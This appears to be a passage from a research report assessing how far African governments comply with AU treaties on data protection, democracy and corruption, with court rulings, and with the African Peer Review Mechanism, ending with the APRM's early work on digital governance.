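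Data-protection investigations can be slow. In South Africa, the credit bureau TransUnion reported a breach in March 2022, and the Information Regulator, the country's data-protection authority, took about two years to issue an enforcement notice. Cenfri reports that the regulator has too little money and too few staff.

### Reading fines and case counts

A published fine is good evidence that a regulator exists, has investigated somebody and is willing to announce the outcome. Nobody could have shown this for Seychelles before 2023. A fine is weak evidence that companies treat data better, and the Meta cases show that it is not evidence that the company paid.

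Counts of cases have a different problem, which is that they depend on how many violations are discovered as well as how many occur. Suppose that 1,000 companies break the law in each of two countries. One regulator has five inspectors and catches 10 of them, while the other has fifty and catches 100. The second country's record looks ten times worse, though companies there have more reason to obey the law. Digital lenders appear repeatedly in the records of Kenya, Nigeria and Uganda, perhaps because they are the worst offenders, but also because their customers know they have been wronged, whereas a patient whose hospital record leaks may never find out.

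Nigeria is a rare case in which the number of compliance filings can be compared with an expected total. In October 2026, the head of the Nigeria Data Protection Commission (NDPC) said that organisations had submitted 41,000 audit filings and registrations that year, up from 630 in the commission's first year, according to EconoTimes' *NDPC Chief Says Compliance Filings Were Below 5% of Expected Level* (2026). That was less than 5 percent of what the commission expected, which implies an expected total of more than 820,000. The commission's head did not explain how he calculated the expected level, and a filing proves only that an organisation submitted a form.

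### Regulators and their own governments

All 20 laws that Raji and colleagues studied apply to public bodies, and governments hold some of the most sensitive data, but cases against public bodies are uncommon. The clearest is South Africa's, where the Information Regulator acted against the Department of Justice after a security breach in 2021. Eswatini's case is more surprising, because the country is an absolute monarchy and its regulator is part of the communications commission. The fine there was tiny, though, and fining a public body mostly moves money from one state account to another, so any deterrent effect has to come from embarrassment.

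Nigeria has relied on orders from the top of government. In June 2024, Paradigm Initiative revealed that websites were selling data from the national identity system for as little as 100 naira. The government first denied it, then opened an investigation. In July 2026, the secretary to the federal government ordered every ministry and agency to comply with the 2023 act, appoint data-protection officers, budget for the work and file their audits. *FG steps up data privacy enforcement in MDAs* (Nnamani, 2026) reports that the heads of these bodies are personally responsible for compliance, but mentions no specific penalty. Such an order may work better than a fine, since a permanent secretary usually cares more about the presidency than about the NDPC. The need for it three years after the act suggests that many ministries had not complied.

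Exemptions put some state conduct beyond the regulator's reach. Andere told IAPP's audience that national security is the most common justification for exemptions in her region, and that the laws rarely make clear when an exemption applies or who may use it. She cited a 2020 Kenyan law that lets security services take personal data from any phone or computer. Kenya's data commissioner can also exempt organisations from parts of the data protection act, a power that one professional association wants parliament to repeal. Mauritius's data protection act does not cover information that ministries and agencies exchange on a "need-to-know basis".

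Some governments are widening these gaps. Ghana's 2012 act required a minister to certify that a national-security exemption applied, which at least produced a signed document that somebody could challenge. The government's 2025 bill drops the certificate. Tech Policy Press' *The State of Data Protection Legislation in Africa*, drawing on Access Now's research, reports that rules on the state are also weak because some governments passed their laws to make way for digital identity and welfare programmes, with the aim of collecting more data.

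### Does any of this depend on the Malabo Convention?

Very little data-protection enforcement in Africa appears to rest on the Malabo Convention. Nigeria, Kenya, South Africa and Uganda have produced most of the best-known cases, and none of them was a party in July 2024. Their regulators acted under national laws, and no published decision seems to rest on the convention.

The parties' laws and regulators look no stronger either. The convention provides for audits, but in Raji and colleagues' sample of 20 countries, three of the six parties have audit provisions, the same proportion as among the other countries (seven of fourteen). The 2021 list of countries without a regulator gives a similar result. Of the 32 countries with laws, 13 had joined the convention by July 2024. Four of those 13 (31 percent) had no regulator in 2021, compared with six of the other 19 (32 percent). The convention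 was not yet in force in 2021, so this comparison shows only that the states that joined were no better prepared than the rest.

Rwanda is a more direct test because it ratified the convention before it passed its data-protection law. It chose an existing government agency, the National Cyber Security Authority, as its regulator, which is hard to reconcile with the independence the convention requires.

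Senegal, by contrast, complies with the convention. Its regulator refused to let an employer record attendance with facial recognition and told the employer to find a less intrusive method, which fits the convention's rule on biometric data. But Senegal's act is older than the convention, so this compliance isn't evidence that the treaty had any effect.

Grace Mutung'u, an independent researcher who spoke alongside Andere, thinks many governments hesitate to join the convention because its protections for civil liberties could limit their security services. If she is right, the convention may still matter to the governments that avoid it, and they are the ones that would have to change most.

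## Democracy and anti-corruption treaties, state reports and court rulings

Unlike the Malabo Convention, the AU's treaties on democracy and corruption require parties to report on their own compliance. Both have been in force long enough to show how governments and the AU treat that duty.

### What the Democracy Charter requires

Parties to the Democracy Charter promise regular, free elections run by an independent national body, and civilian control of the armed forces. Article 23 lists illegal ways of taking or keeping power, including military coups, an incumbent's refusal to leave after losing an election, and constitutional amendments that block a democratic change of government. Engel (2019) notes in *The 2007 African Charter on Democracy, Elections and Governance* that governments weakened the AU Commission's draft on presidents who seek a third term.

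The Charter's provisions on elections are clear enough that a government that rigs one can hardly blame vague wording. *Endogenous and Exogenous Limits of the African Charter* (Wasiński, 2018) divided the Charter's substantive text into 81 provisions and scored each from 0 to 3 on how well it could guide a government. A provision lost a point if, for example, it set only a broad aim, such as promoting a culture of tolerance. The average score was 2. All five provisions on elections scored 3, while those on the "culture of democracy and peace" averaged 1. Wasiński acknowledges that the scoring involves some judgement.

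### Why ratification took five years

Engel found that the fifteen states whose ratifications brought the Charter into force in 2012 took an average of 22 months to ratify it after signing, and two more to deposit the document. As with the Malabo Convention, most of the delay was in domestic ratification.

He suspected that authoritarian governments were reluctant to join, so he compared the Freedom House ratings of states that had ratified by January 2012 with those of states that had not signed. The ratings run from 1 (most free) to 7 (least free). Ratifiers averaged 4.13 on political rights, only slightly better than the non-signers' 4.5. Chad, rated 7, had ratified, while Cape Verde, rated 1, had not signed.

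Engel's other explanations are about how the AU works. Its members decide by consensus, on the unspoken understanding that nobody will force a government to follow a policy it dislikes. Voting for a democracy treaty also pleases donors, and the AU Commission drafts texts faster than governments accept them. These explanations are plausible, but he can't confirm them because the AU publishes no minutes or voting records of its summits.

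### Two reports from 39 parties

Article 49 requires each party to report every two years, counting from 2012. Ghana, a party from the start, should therefore have submitted seven reports by February 2026. The AU only adopted guidelines for these reports in January 2016, two years after the first were due.

Songa and Tessema (2024), in *Strengthening democratic governance in Africa through state reporting*, found that only two of the Charter's 39 parties had reported to the AU Commission, Togo in 2017 and Rwanda in 2019. The guidelines allow nine months for a review, but both countries received the AU's observations in August 2024, seven years after Togo reported and five years after Rwanda did. The AU examined the reports in closed sessions and did not publish them or its observations, so outsiders can't check whether either government acted on the observations.

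Togo's case also shows that a state can report without complying. In May 2024, three months before Togo received the AU's observations, its president signed a new constitution that ended direct presidential elections and let him stay in power without a term limit.

Engel blames the slow start partly on the Peace and Security Council, the AU's main decision-making body between summits. Its members are supposed to respect constitutional government, but between 2004 and 2018 they averaged worse scores on political rights than AU members as a whole (4.89 against 4.47). (Engel writes that the gap was 0.77, but his yearly figures give 0.42.) He infers that governments worried about their own survival had little interest in making the reports work. His evidence is thin, because the AU Commission runs the reporting system, not the Council. In October 2016 the Commission still had not finished the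 benchmarks it needed to judge the reports.

Songa and Tessema list several other causes: weak political will, a shortage of money at the AU, and governments' complaints that they have too many reports to write. This complaint has some merit, but governments have a better record of reporting to the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights, which also expects a report every two years. The Commission publishes states' reports, accepts rival "shadow" reports from campaigners, questions governments in open session and publishes its conclusions. Its *Status of submission of Periodic Reports by States Parties to the Charter* (2026) lists which states have reported. Governments are still often late. Kenya, for example, combined its eighth to eleventh reports into one.

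Openness may explain some of the difference, because campaigners can embarrass a government over a missing report only if they know it is missing. But the African Commission has also had about 25 more years to get states into the habit of reporting.

### The Corruption Convention and its advisory board

Parties to the AU's Corruption Convention must make bribery a crime, require officials to declare their assets, and set up independent anti-corruption agencies. They had to report within a year after the Convention took effect in August 2006, and their national agencies must report annually after that.

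An Advisory Board on Corruption, made up of eleven experts, receives these reports and tells the Executive Council how each party is doing. The first reports were due in 2007, but the AU did not set up the board until May 2009. Since then, few parties have reported every year. The board can advise governments and report on them, but it cannot punish them.

The board's late start weakens Friel's suggestion that a follow-up body helps explain the convention's slightly positive result in her statistical test. The board existed for less than three of the thirteen years she studied. If the convention did any good in that period, most of it probably had other causes.

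### Suspension after coups

Suspension after a coup is the only sanction the AU uses often. Wasiński cites research showing that the AU suspended the country in 92 percent of cases between 2000 and 2015. It has been almost as consistent since 2020.

| Country | Seizure of power | AU response | What had followed by the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mali | August 2020 and May 2021 | Suspended both times | No presidential election; the coup leader has a renewable five-year term |
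| Chad | April 2021 | Not suspended | The new ruler won the 2024 election |
| Guinea | September 2021 | Suspended | The coup leader won the December 2025 election |
| Sudan | October 2021 | Suspended | Civil war since April 2023 |
| Burkina Faso | January and September 2022 | Suspended after the first | Military rule extended by five years in 2024 |
| Niger | July 2023 | Suspended | The coup leader began a five-year term in 2025 |
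| Gabon | August 2023 | Suspended until April 2025 | The coup leader won the April 2025 election |
| Madagascar | October 2025 | Suspended | The coup leader became president |
| Guinea-Bissau | November 2025 | Suspended | A general took over for a promised one-year transition |

That makes eleven seizures of power in a little over five years, compared with the eight Friel counted in all of the 2000s. An AU governance report cited by Songa and Tessema, which uses a broader definition, counted 18 unconstitutional changes of government between 2003 and 2022. Six of them came in the last four years of that period, twice the earlier annual rate. Suspension was close to certain throughout, so it can't explain why coups became rare and then common again. It may still have deterred some plotters, but there is no way to count the coups it prevented.

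The record on returning to elected rule is also poor. By the end of 2025, three of the nine countries had held presidential elections, and in each country the man who had taken power won.

Article 25(4) of the Charter also sets a much heavier penalty than suspension, barring people who seize power from standing in the election that restores constitutional order. If the AU enforced this, a coup would lose much of its appeal. But in 2014 the Peace and Security Council readmitted Egypt after Abdel Fattah el-Sisi, the general who had removed its elected president, won the presidency himself. Egypt was not a party to the Charter, and the Council said its decision set no precedent. In April 2025 it readmitted Gabon after that country's coup leader was also elected president. Chad and Guinea were both parties to the Charter, but the rulers who had seized power there still stood for election.

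ECOWAS has tried harsher measures, imposing trade and financial sanctions on Mali and Niger and threatening to use force in Niger. In January 2025 Mali, Burkina Faso and Niger left the bloc. A regional organisation can't raise its penalties very far if members are free to leave, especially when several leave together.

### How often states carry out rulings

The best early measurement of compliance is a 2007 study by the legal scholars Frans Viljoen and Lirette Louw. It covers 1994 to 2004 and traces what governments did in 44 cases after the African Commission found that they had violated human rights. The Commission's recommendations are not binding in the way that a court's judgments are.

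| Outcome | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Full compliance | 6 | 14% |
| Partial compliance | 14 | 32% |
| Situational compliance | 7 | 16% |
| No compliance | 13 | 30% |
| Unclear | 4 | 9% |

Compliance is "situational" when a change in circumstances resolves the problem, for instance when a new government releases its predecessor's prisoners. Viljoen and Louw were right to separate these cases, because the recommendation probably had little effect on the outcome. They found that political conditions, such as a stable and open system of government, predicted compliance better than legal factors did.

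States have fully carried out few judgments of the African Court on Human and Peoples' Rights, even though the judgments are binding. By November 2024 the Court had delivered more than 400 decisions, according to its *Status of Implementation of Decisions of African Court* (2025), though many decisions are procedural. The legal scholar Ayeni, using the Court's figures, reports that it had found violations in 84 cases against ten states. Only Burkina Faso had fully carried out any of these judgments, in two cases, or about 2 percent of the total. In October 2023 the Court's president, Imani Aboud, gave a higher figure of less than 10 percent of its decisions (allAfrica), but she may have been counting differently.

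Neither figure is directly comparable with Viljoen and Louw's 14 percent. Some judgments were recent, and a count of full implementation excludes states that did only part of what the Court ordered. TRT Afrika's *African Court* quotes an official who says governments rarely report the parts they have carried out. Tanzania was also the subject of 17 of the 43 decisions that the African Court on Human and Peoples' Rights (2025) lists for 2024. If the 84 cases have a similar mix, the low rate partly reflects that government's refusals.

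Even so, binding force does not seem to have helped much. Burkina Faso's two cases are probably those of Norbert Zongo, a journalist murdered during Blaise Compaoré's presidency, and Lohé Issa Konaté, an editor jailed for defamation. The Court ruled on both in 2014, and a popular uprising removed Compaoré in October of that year. The later governments that paid compensation and changed the press law had much less to lose from admitting fault. Viljoen and Louw might well have called at least part of this situational compliance.

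Kenya's treatment of the Ogiek, an indigenous people of the Mau Forest, is more typical. In 2017 the Court ruled that Kenya had violated their rights by evicting them. At a hearing in November 2024 Kenya told the judges that it had not complied and asked for three more months. On 4 December 2025 the Court found that Kenya still had not paid the compensation, given the Ogiek title to their land or set up the development fund it had ordered, according to a summary by GhaLII, a Ghanaian legal database. allAfrica's *African Court On Human and Peoples' Rights Issues New Orders to Kenya* reports that Kenya also had not begun consultations on leases held by third parties on Ogiek land, and that the Court issued new orders in response.

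Some court orders are difficult for any government to carry out. Dividing up a forest, for example, means surveying land and bargaining with leaseholders. Paying compensation is much simpler, yet it is among the orders that governments carry out least. Sarr reports this finding from a 2026 study by the Institute for Human Rights and Development in Africa, which held discussions with officials, lawyers and victims in seven countries. The finding suggests that, at least for compensation orders, unwillingness matters more than weak capacity.

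The AU's Executive Council is responsible for pressing governments to obey the Court. In early 2024 it asked for a study of why compliance was so low. The Court reported at the end of the year that it could not afford consultants to do the study.

States can also make it harder to sue them. Individuals and campaign groups can take a state to the Court directly only if it has made a special declaration allowing this. Amnesty International counted twelve states that had ever done so, and by July 2026 five of them had withdrawn: Rwanda, Tanzania, Benin, Côte d'Ivoire and Tunisia. Tunisia was the subject of five of the Court's decisions in 2024 and withdrew the following year. A government loses very little by withdrawing, while staying in exposes it to rulings that may embarrass it even if it ignores them.

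### Internet shutdowns

Internet shutdowns are a useful test of African rules on technology because governments often impose them during elections and protests. They are also easier to observe than the quality of a data regulator, since outsiders can detect them within minutes.

The African Commission condemned internet shutdowns in a 2016 resolution. In its 2019 declaration on freedom of expression, it told states not to disrupt internet access for any part of the population, and in March 2024 it adopted a further resolution specifically on shutdowns during elections. These texts are not binding, but they interpret the right to free expression in the African Charter on Human and Peoples' Rights, which is binding.

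Togo shut down the internet during protests in September 2017, and Amnesty International's Togolese branch sued, along with other groups and a journalist. In June 2020 the ECOWAS Court ruled that the shutdown had no legal basis. It ordered Togo to pay each applicant 2 million CFA francs (about $3,500) and to prevent a repetition. Whether or not Togo paid, it did not prevent a repetition. During new protests in June 2025, people in Togo again lost access to several social-media platforms.

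Nigeria suspended Twitter in June 2021, after the company deleted a post by President Muhammadu Buhari. The ECOWAS Court ruled the ban unlawful in July 2022 and told Nigeria not to repeat it. The government had lifted the ban six months before the ruling, after reaching a deal with Twitter, so the ruling can't have restored access. Nigeria does not appear to have repeated the ban. The ruling may have discouraged it from doing so, but so may the cost of the first ban to Nigerian businesses.

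The campaign group Access Now counted a record 21 internet shutdowns in 15 African countries in 2024. Tanzania cut off the internet on election day in October 2025 and kept it off for several days. Uganda also cut off the internet shortly before its election in January 2026. Both shutdowns came after the African Commission's resolution on elections. Tanzanians and Ugandans can't take their governments to the African Court directly, since Tanzania withdrew its declaration allowing such cases and Uganda never made one.

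A government needs no regulator, budget or technical staff to comply with a ban on shutdowns, so lack of capacity is no excuse. Downs's argument fits these cases better because the temptation to break the rule is greatest during a disputed election, and the expected penalty is a few thousand dollars and a critical judgment several years later.

### Has enforcement grown stronger?

Wiebusch and his colleagues argue that the AU has become better at enforcing democratic commitments. Governments have turned declarations into binding treaties, technical experts have taken over much of the monitoring from diplomats, and courts now rule on elections. Good evidence supports their argument. In 2016 the African Court held, in a case against Côte d'Ivoire, that the Democracy Charter is a human-rights instrument, so people can sue under it. Election observers have also become more professional. The AU's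 2025 mission to Tanzania said openly that the election had not met AU standards.

The later actions of governments and AU leaders support the sceptics. Côte d'Ivoire reformed its electoral commission in 2019, though opposition parties said the government still dominated it. In April 2020, after the Court ordered it to suspend an arrest warrant for an opposition leader, Côte d'Ivoire withdrew the right of individuals to sue. The number of states that individuals could sue directly fell from nine in early 2019 to seven by July 2026. After Tanzania's election, the chairperson of the AU Commission congratulated the winner before the observers gave their verdict. allAfrica's *African Elections* (2026), an analysis of the AU's response to the 2025 elections, concludes that the AU puts procedure ahead of genuine competition.

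Article 46 of the Charter lets the AU punish any violation, not only coups. Wasiński found in 2018 that it had used this power only in response to coups. He sees the lack of defined penalties as part of the problem, because a government that rigs an election or ignores its reporting duty can't tell what it risks. Clearer penalties would help only if heads of state were willing to impose them on one another, and their leniency towards coup leaders suggests that most are not.

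Wiebusch and his colleagues expected implementation to vary widely between countries and subjects, and predicted late and limited reporting. Their argument describes the AU's laws and institutions well, but the sceptics are closer to the truth about how governments behave. Still, the two Burkina Faso judgments show that a ruling can help a new government that already wants to change course.

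## The African Peer Review Mechanism

The African Peer Review Mechanism (APRM) relies on persuasion and has no court or automatic suspension to enforce its findings. Governments that join let African experts examine how they run their countries, and each leader then discusses the findings with other heads of state. The APRM began in 2003 as part of the New Partnership for Africa's Development, a plan in which African leaders promised better government partly to attract investment and aid. Its reviewers have sometimes been blunt, criticising ethnic politics in Kenya before the violence of 2007–2008 and hostility to foreigners in South Africa before the attacks of 2008.

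### How a review works

A country joins the mechanism when its government signs a memorandum of understanding. Open Society Foundations' *The African Peer Review Mechanism* (2010) explains that the memorandum works like a treaty, because only signatories face review. But the mechanism is much quicker to join than the Malabo Convention. Six governments signed the memorandum at the March 2003 meeting that adopted it, and it took effect at once.

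The new member appoints a minister or senior official to run the process, sets up a national commission that should include people from outside government, and hires research institutes to write a self-assessment. The self-assessment is based on a long questionnaire, which originally covered politics, economic management, corporate governance and social development. Campaigners, businesses and other citizens are supposed to contribute to the self-assessment, which the government can keep secret.

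Next, an expert team visits the country to check conditions there for itself. Its leader comes from the Panel of Eminent Persons, a small group meant to protect the reviews from political interference, and other team members come from bodies such as the African Development Bank. The team drafts a country review report and shows it to the government. Under the scheme's founding document, the government's objections go into an appendix, so the government can dispute a finding but can't delete it. The government also finalises a National Programme of Action, which lists what it will do about the problems.

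The heads of state of member countries discuss both documents with the president concerned at a meeting called the APR Forum. The report then goes to an AU summit and becomes public. After that, the government is supposed to report every year on how it is carrying out its programme.

If a government shows no will to fix its problems, the founding document allows the other leaders to warn it that they will take "appropriate measures" by a certain date. They appear never to have done so.

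### Members, reviews and money

Somalia became the 45th member in February 2026, when its president signed the memorandum in Addis Ababa, according to Horseed Media's *Somalia joins African Peer Review Mechanism* (2026). The 45 members make up 82 percent of the AU. In 2018 the AU Assembly wanted every African state to join by 2023, but the target is now 2028.

Reviews have not kept up. The counts below come from Open Society Foundations for 2009, Gruzd's *The African Peer Review Mechanism* (2014) for 2013, APRM (2018) for 2018, and APRM's strategic plan (2025) for the latest figures.

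| Date | Members | Countries with a completed first review |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2009 | 30 | 12 |
| End of 2013 | 33 | 17 |
| End of 2018 | 37 | 21 |
| April 2025 | 44 | 26 |

Seventeen countries completed first reviews in the eight years from 2006 to 2013, but only nine did in the next eleven years. Some members have done nothing for so long that the strategic plan calls them dormant.

The gaps between reviews are longer still. The founding document called for a new review every two to four years. Ghana was the first country reviewed, in January 2006, and on a four-year cycle its sixth review would have been due in 2026. But according to *Next Time Better?*, a paper on how to design second reviews, no country had completed a full second review after twelve years of the scheme. Kenya was the first, in early 2017, more than ten years after its first review, and Uganda followed in 2018.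 By April 2025, five countries had completed a second review. Tanzania had its first review in January 2013 and was still preparing for its second in September 2025, according to SAIIA's *APRM Popular Sensitisation Project in Tanzania*.

(The South African Institute of International Affairs, or SAIIA, is a think-tank that has followed the scheme since it began.)

Money is one reason for the delays. Gruzd found that African governments had paid for more than 60 percent of the scheme's work at continental level in its first decade. By February 2020 the AU had merged the APRM's budget into its own, according to the African Union's *Decision on the Report of the African Peer Review Mechanism*, but the 2025 plan still describes the APRM as too dependent on outside funders. Some of them withheld money because the APRM had failed to meet their audit requirements. Those funders did not pay for country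 reviews, and many governments can't easily afford the self-assessment. Algeria made a voluntary contribution of $1 million while its president chaired the Forum from 2024 to 2026, according to Radio Algérie's *President of the Republic : Algeria Repositioned the African Peer Review Mechanism* (2026).

Management was also poor. Semela's 2021 SAIIA paper, *Assessing the Implications of the APRM's Expanded Mandate*, reports that the secretariat had gone more than seven years without a permanent chief executive when heads of state tried to revive the scheme in 2016. The heads of state also gave the scheme new jobs. It now publishes a report on governance across Africa, advises governments on their credit ratings and is supposed to give early warning of conflicts. Critics say these jobs distract it from reviewing countries. Semela doubts this, because the scheme completed 10 reviews between 2017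 and 2020, compared with 17 in its first decade. However, some recent reviews have been "targeted" at a single subject, such as youth unemployment in Namibia, and these are much easier for a government to accept than an inspection of its elections and courts.

### How researchers have studied the reviews

The Open Society Foundations' compilation covers Algeria, Benin, Burkina Faso, Ghana, Kenya, Mauritius, Nigeria, Rwanda and South Africa. Authors from each country described how the government organised its review and how far campaign groups could take part. They mostly did not analyse the recommendations or what happened to them, so the studies are good evidence of who controlled a review but show little about what it achieved.

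Gruzd's report for SAIIA, based on documents, interviews and an online survey, concludes that the scheme has led to new laws, policies and institutions, and that its country reports are frank and credible. SAIIA has an interest in the scheme's survival because it runs projects to help campaigners take part in reviews, but it has often criticised the scheme. *Addressing the African Peer Review Mechanism's Programmes of Action*, for example, concludes that the programmes written by South Africa and Rwanda left out most of the reviewers' recommendations.

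The APRM's own evaluations are weaker evidence. A 2019 assessment, based on feedback from governments and other participants, credited the scheme with opening up political debate and speeding up ratification of AU treaties. For the 2025 plan, evaluators asked staff and partner organisations what the previous plan had achieved. The evaluators acknowledge that nobody verified the answers and that most respondents supplied little or no data.

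### Kenya before and after the 2007 election

Graça Machel, a former education minister of Mozambique, led the team that visited Kenya in October 2005. The team's report, which heads of state discussed in mid-2006, described a country whose politicians competed along ethnic lines for a very powerful presidency. The most serious problems it listed included land disputes, inequality, youth unemployment and the unfinished rewriting of the constitution.

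President Mwai Kibaki's government broadly accepted this diagnosis and promised constitutional and land reform. It had completed neither by the election of December 2007, about eighteen months later. Kibaki had also replaced most of the electoral commissioners without consulting the opposition, although the parties had agreed in 1997 to share these appointments. When the commission declared him the winner of a disputed count, supporters of the two sides attacked each other and police shot protesters. More than 1,100 people died, and several hundred thousand fled their homes.

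Kenya then carried out many of the reviewers' recommendations. Kofi Annan, the former United Nations secretary-general, mediated a power-sharing deal in February 2008 that committed both sides to constitutional and land reform and to reducing regional inequality. The government adopted a land policy in 2009. A new constitution in 2010 limited the president's powers and gave money and authority to 47 counties.

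The violence and the mediation explain these reforms much better than the review does. The review may still have helped, because Machel was one of the three mediators and already knew the issues well. But Kenyans knew before the review that elections were dangerous, since ethnic violence had also accompanied those of 1992 and 1997. The government knew the warning was credible, but acting on it would have weakened the presidency just before an election that the president might lose.

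### South Africa and the attacks of 2008

South Africa's review was the fastest among the early members, taking less than two years from launch to the discussion by heads of state in July 2007. The public service minister, Geraldine Fraser-Moleketi, ran the process for the government and also chaired the national commission, which was supposed to be independent. Adebayo Adedeji, a Nigerian economist, led the visiting team.

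The team found that hostility towards migrants from other African countries was growing, and urged the government to stop it early. President Thabo Mbeki's government replied that the finding was simply untrue, and its programme of action included no serious plan to deal with the problem.

In May 2008, mobs attacked foreigners in Alexandra, a township in Johannesburg, and the violence spread to other cities. It killed 62 people, about a third of them South Africans, and drove tens of thousands from their homes. The government sent in the army and opened shelters. In July, Mbeki still rejected the word "xenophobia" and blamed criminals. There were more attacks in 2015, but the government launched a national action plan against racism and xenophobia only in 2019. Further attacks followed later that year.

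South Africa's government, unlike Kenya's, disputed the facts. A lack of money or staff is very unlikely to have been the obstacle, because South Africa is one of Africa's richest states and had completed the review itself on time. Admitting the problem would have embarrassed a president who had helped to found the scheme and had built his foreign policy around African unity.

These two cases may make the reviewers look better at predicting crises than they were. If each of the first twelve reports listed ten serious dangers, that would make 120 warnings, and two successes among them would show little about how often the reviewers were right. Nobody seems to have counted the dangers that never materialised, or the crises that the reviewers missed. In Mali, Burkina Faso and Sudan, soldiers seized power after the country had completed a first review.

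### Uganda's development plans

*A framework for Made in Africa Evaluation* (Kizito, Tshiyoyo and Mazenda, 2025) is the best recent study of whether governments use the reviews. It is based on interviews with 35 people in Uganda in early 2023, some of them in group discussions, about the country's 2008 and 2018 reviews. Of the 35, 24 said the government had used the findings directly in its national development plans, seven said it had used them selectively, and four said it had not used them.

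The figure for direct use is 69 percent, but the researchers chose participants for their work on the reviews. Eleven of the 35 belonged to the national secretariat that ran the reviews, and six were planners responsible for adding the recommendations to the plans. The sample included no separate group of opposition politicians or journalists. Kizito and colleagues acknowledge the risk of bias and warn that the results may not apply to other countries.

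Participants said the first review came at a good time because the planning authority was about to write Uganda's first National Development Plan, for 2010 to 2015, so drafters could use the report from the start. They also said foreign donors had paid for wide consultation and a publicity campaign.

By the second review, donor funding had dwindled and the government had not replaced it. Consultation became selective. Consultants mostly compiled information that ministries had already collected, and some politicians attacked the methods when the findings were politically sensitive. Participants said the government then made less use of the results.

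Even the first review's success is limited to getting recommendations into national plans, and the study did not check whether the government then carried them out. Some participants also said that officials used the reports to justify decisions they had already made, especially on democracy. In December 2017, during the second review, Uganda's parliament removed the age limit that would have stopped President Yoweri Museveni from standing again. Museveni has chaired the APR Forum since February 2026.

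### Which recommendations governments carry out

The table shows what happened to five issues from the reviews in Kenya, South Africa and Uganda. One is "floor-crossing", which critics raised during South Africa's review. The rule let members of parliament change party and keep their seats.

| Issue | Main cost to the government | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Kenya: a less powerful presidency | Political control | Nothing before the violence; new constitution in 2010 |
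| Kenya: land reform | Conflict with powerful landowners | Policy adopted in 2009, after the violence |
| South Africa: hostility to migrants | Embarrassment | Government denied the problem; national plan in 2019 |
| South Africa: floor-crossing | A few extra seats for the ruling party | Parliament ended it in January 2009 |
| Uganda: development needs | Money that the new plan would allocate anyway | Planners used the report in the 2010 plan |

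The recommendations that governments carried out promptly fitted something they were already doing. Ugandan planners needed material for a plan, and South Africa's ruling party had decided at its December 2007 conference to end floor-crossing. This makes it hard to credit the review, since recommendations that match existing plans are the easiest to carry out and the least likely to have changed what a government does.

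In Kenya and South Africa, the political consequences of reform mattered more than its financial cost. Financial cost matters more for the long lists of roads, schools and clinics in many programmes. Open Society Foundations criticises governments for turning their programmes into a "laundry list" of development needs, which can make them so expensive that failing to carry them out is weak evidence of a government's intentions. A shorter list of changes to laws and appointments would be a better test of those intentions.

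A recommendation that needs money needs a place in the budget. Uganda's parliament gave the review's secretariat no separate budget, so the secretariat shared the planning authority's budget and relied on donors. Finance ministries had little reason to fund a programme of action that was separate from the national plan. The APRM now plans a Governance Support Programme that would help pay for reforms. This should help governments that want to act, but money probably would not have changed Mbeki's mind about xenophobia.

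Campaigners' access to the process affects which problems reach the report. In several of the nine countries, a government department kept tight control, and the authors thought officials cared more about completing the review than about what people said. Uganda's questionnaire was only in English, and its government appointed the members of the national commission, some of them for their loyalty, according to participants. Kenyan and South African campaigners had more freedom to complain, and those two countries' reports were unusually frank. But neither government acted in time on the most important warning, so access seems to improve the reports much more than it improves what governments do about them.

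The APRM's country reports become public, unlike the state reports under the Democracy Charter. People in South Africa could therefore show in May 2008 that their government had dismissed a specific warning a few months earlier. Such exposure embarrasses a government, but usually only after the damage is done.

Follow-up is probably the weakest step. Several governments closed their review offices after the first review, leaving nobody to write progress reports or follow up with ministries. According to the 2025 plan, a change of government also often disrupts these offices because they lack a firm basis in law. There is some routine follow-up on continental decisions. In September 2026, officials from member states met to discuss carrying out the recommendations of that February's Forum, according to APS's *Chaib takes part in 41st session of APRM Focal Points Committee*. A country's own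 programme depends mainly on whether its government wants to keep checking itself. Reviews in other fields can have market consequences, such as airlines losing access to routes, but the APRM has nothing comparable.

### Learning and dialogue

Defenders of the APRM argue that judging it by compliance is unfair. Its rules let countries at very different levels of development join, and SAIIA's *APRM FAQs* explains that reviewers do not pass or fail them. Gruzd thinks its main benefits are that it has made presidents more comfortable discussing their countries' problems, given African governments and campaigners a shared vocabulary for governance, and spread good ideas. A harsher scheme might also have attracted fewer members, and a government that expects punishment has good reason to hide information.

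Some evidence supports the defence. Kenya has adapted the model for its counties, which now review one another, and APRM members have discussed the Kenyan scheme as an example for other countries. Open Society Foundations criticises how governments ran the reviews but still considers them a real opportunity for national debate. In Kenya and South Africa, the reviews gave campaigners a detailed official document that supported many of their complaints.

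Still, presidents can learn from one another only if they attend the meetings. The 2025 plan reports that fewer heads of state have been taking part, and says that the scheme can't succeed unless this changes. At the February 2026 Forum, Algeria's prime minister delivered the outgoing chair's speech. Learning also requires checking what worked, but only five of 26 countries had done this through a second review by April 2025. Uganda used its second review less than its first, whereas a government learning to use reviews should have used it more.

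So the scheme has been better at encouraging debate than at changing policy, though the debate has been rather irregular. The best debates took place inside countries, during first reviews that had enough money for wide consultation, but several governments then let them lapse.

### What is missing from the case studies

None of these studies has a comparison group, so researchers don't know what Kenya would have done without its review. The nine countries in the compilation all volunteered and had started a review by 2010, when more than half of the scheme's members had not completed one. Their governments may already have been more open to criticism or more eager to please donors.

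Friel's cross-country regression did not link APRM membership to more democracy. But she measured joining, and a country that signs the memorandum and then does nothing for a decade has had little exposure to the review process. It would be more useful to compare members that have completed a review with members still waiting for one, although that comparison would also be imperfect because some governments stall. Mauritius, for instance, began its self-assessment in 2004 and had still not completed the process by mid-2010.

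A researcher could also compare recommendations within a single country, separating those already in the government's plans when the reviewers arrived from those that were new. If the government carried out a fair number of the new ones, and did so faster than it had dealt with similar problems before, that would be much better evidence that the review had an effect than an overall completion rate. The country reports and many national plans are public, so this would not be especially expensive, though deciding which recommendations count as new would take some judgement.

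### Work on AI and digital governance

The APRM has started to work on digital government but does not appear to have reviewed any country's oversight of AI. Its 2025 plan adds e-governance, the use of digital technology in public administration, as the sixth subject of its reviews. The plan mentions AI mainly as a trend that affects elections and public services, and as a tool that the APRM could use.

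In November 2025, experts met to look for gaps in a draft policy paper on e-governance, according to ICEGOV's *Agenda Expert Meeting* (2025). A year earlier, the Internet Governance Forum's *Future of Governance in Africa* (2024) outlined a workshop on AI, human rights and what African governments should do together. In mid-2026 the APRM was advertising for an expert on young people's digital innovation for its 2027 report on African governance. All of this is preparation, and most of it concerns how governments can use technology better rather than how they should control its risks.

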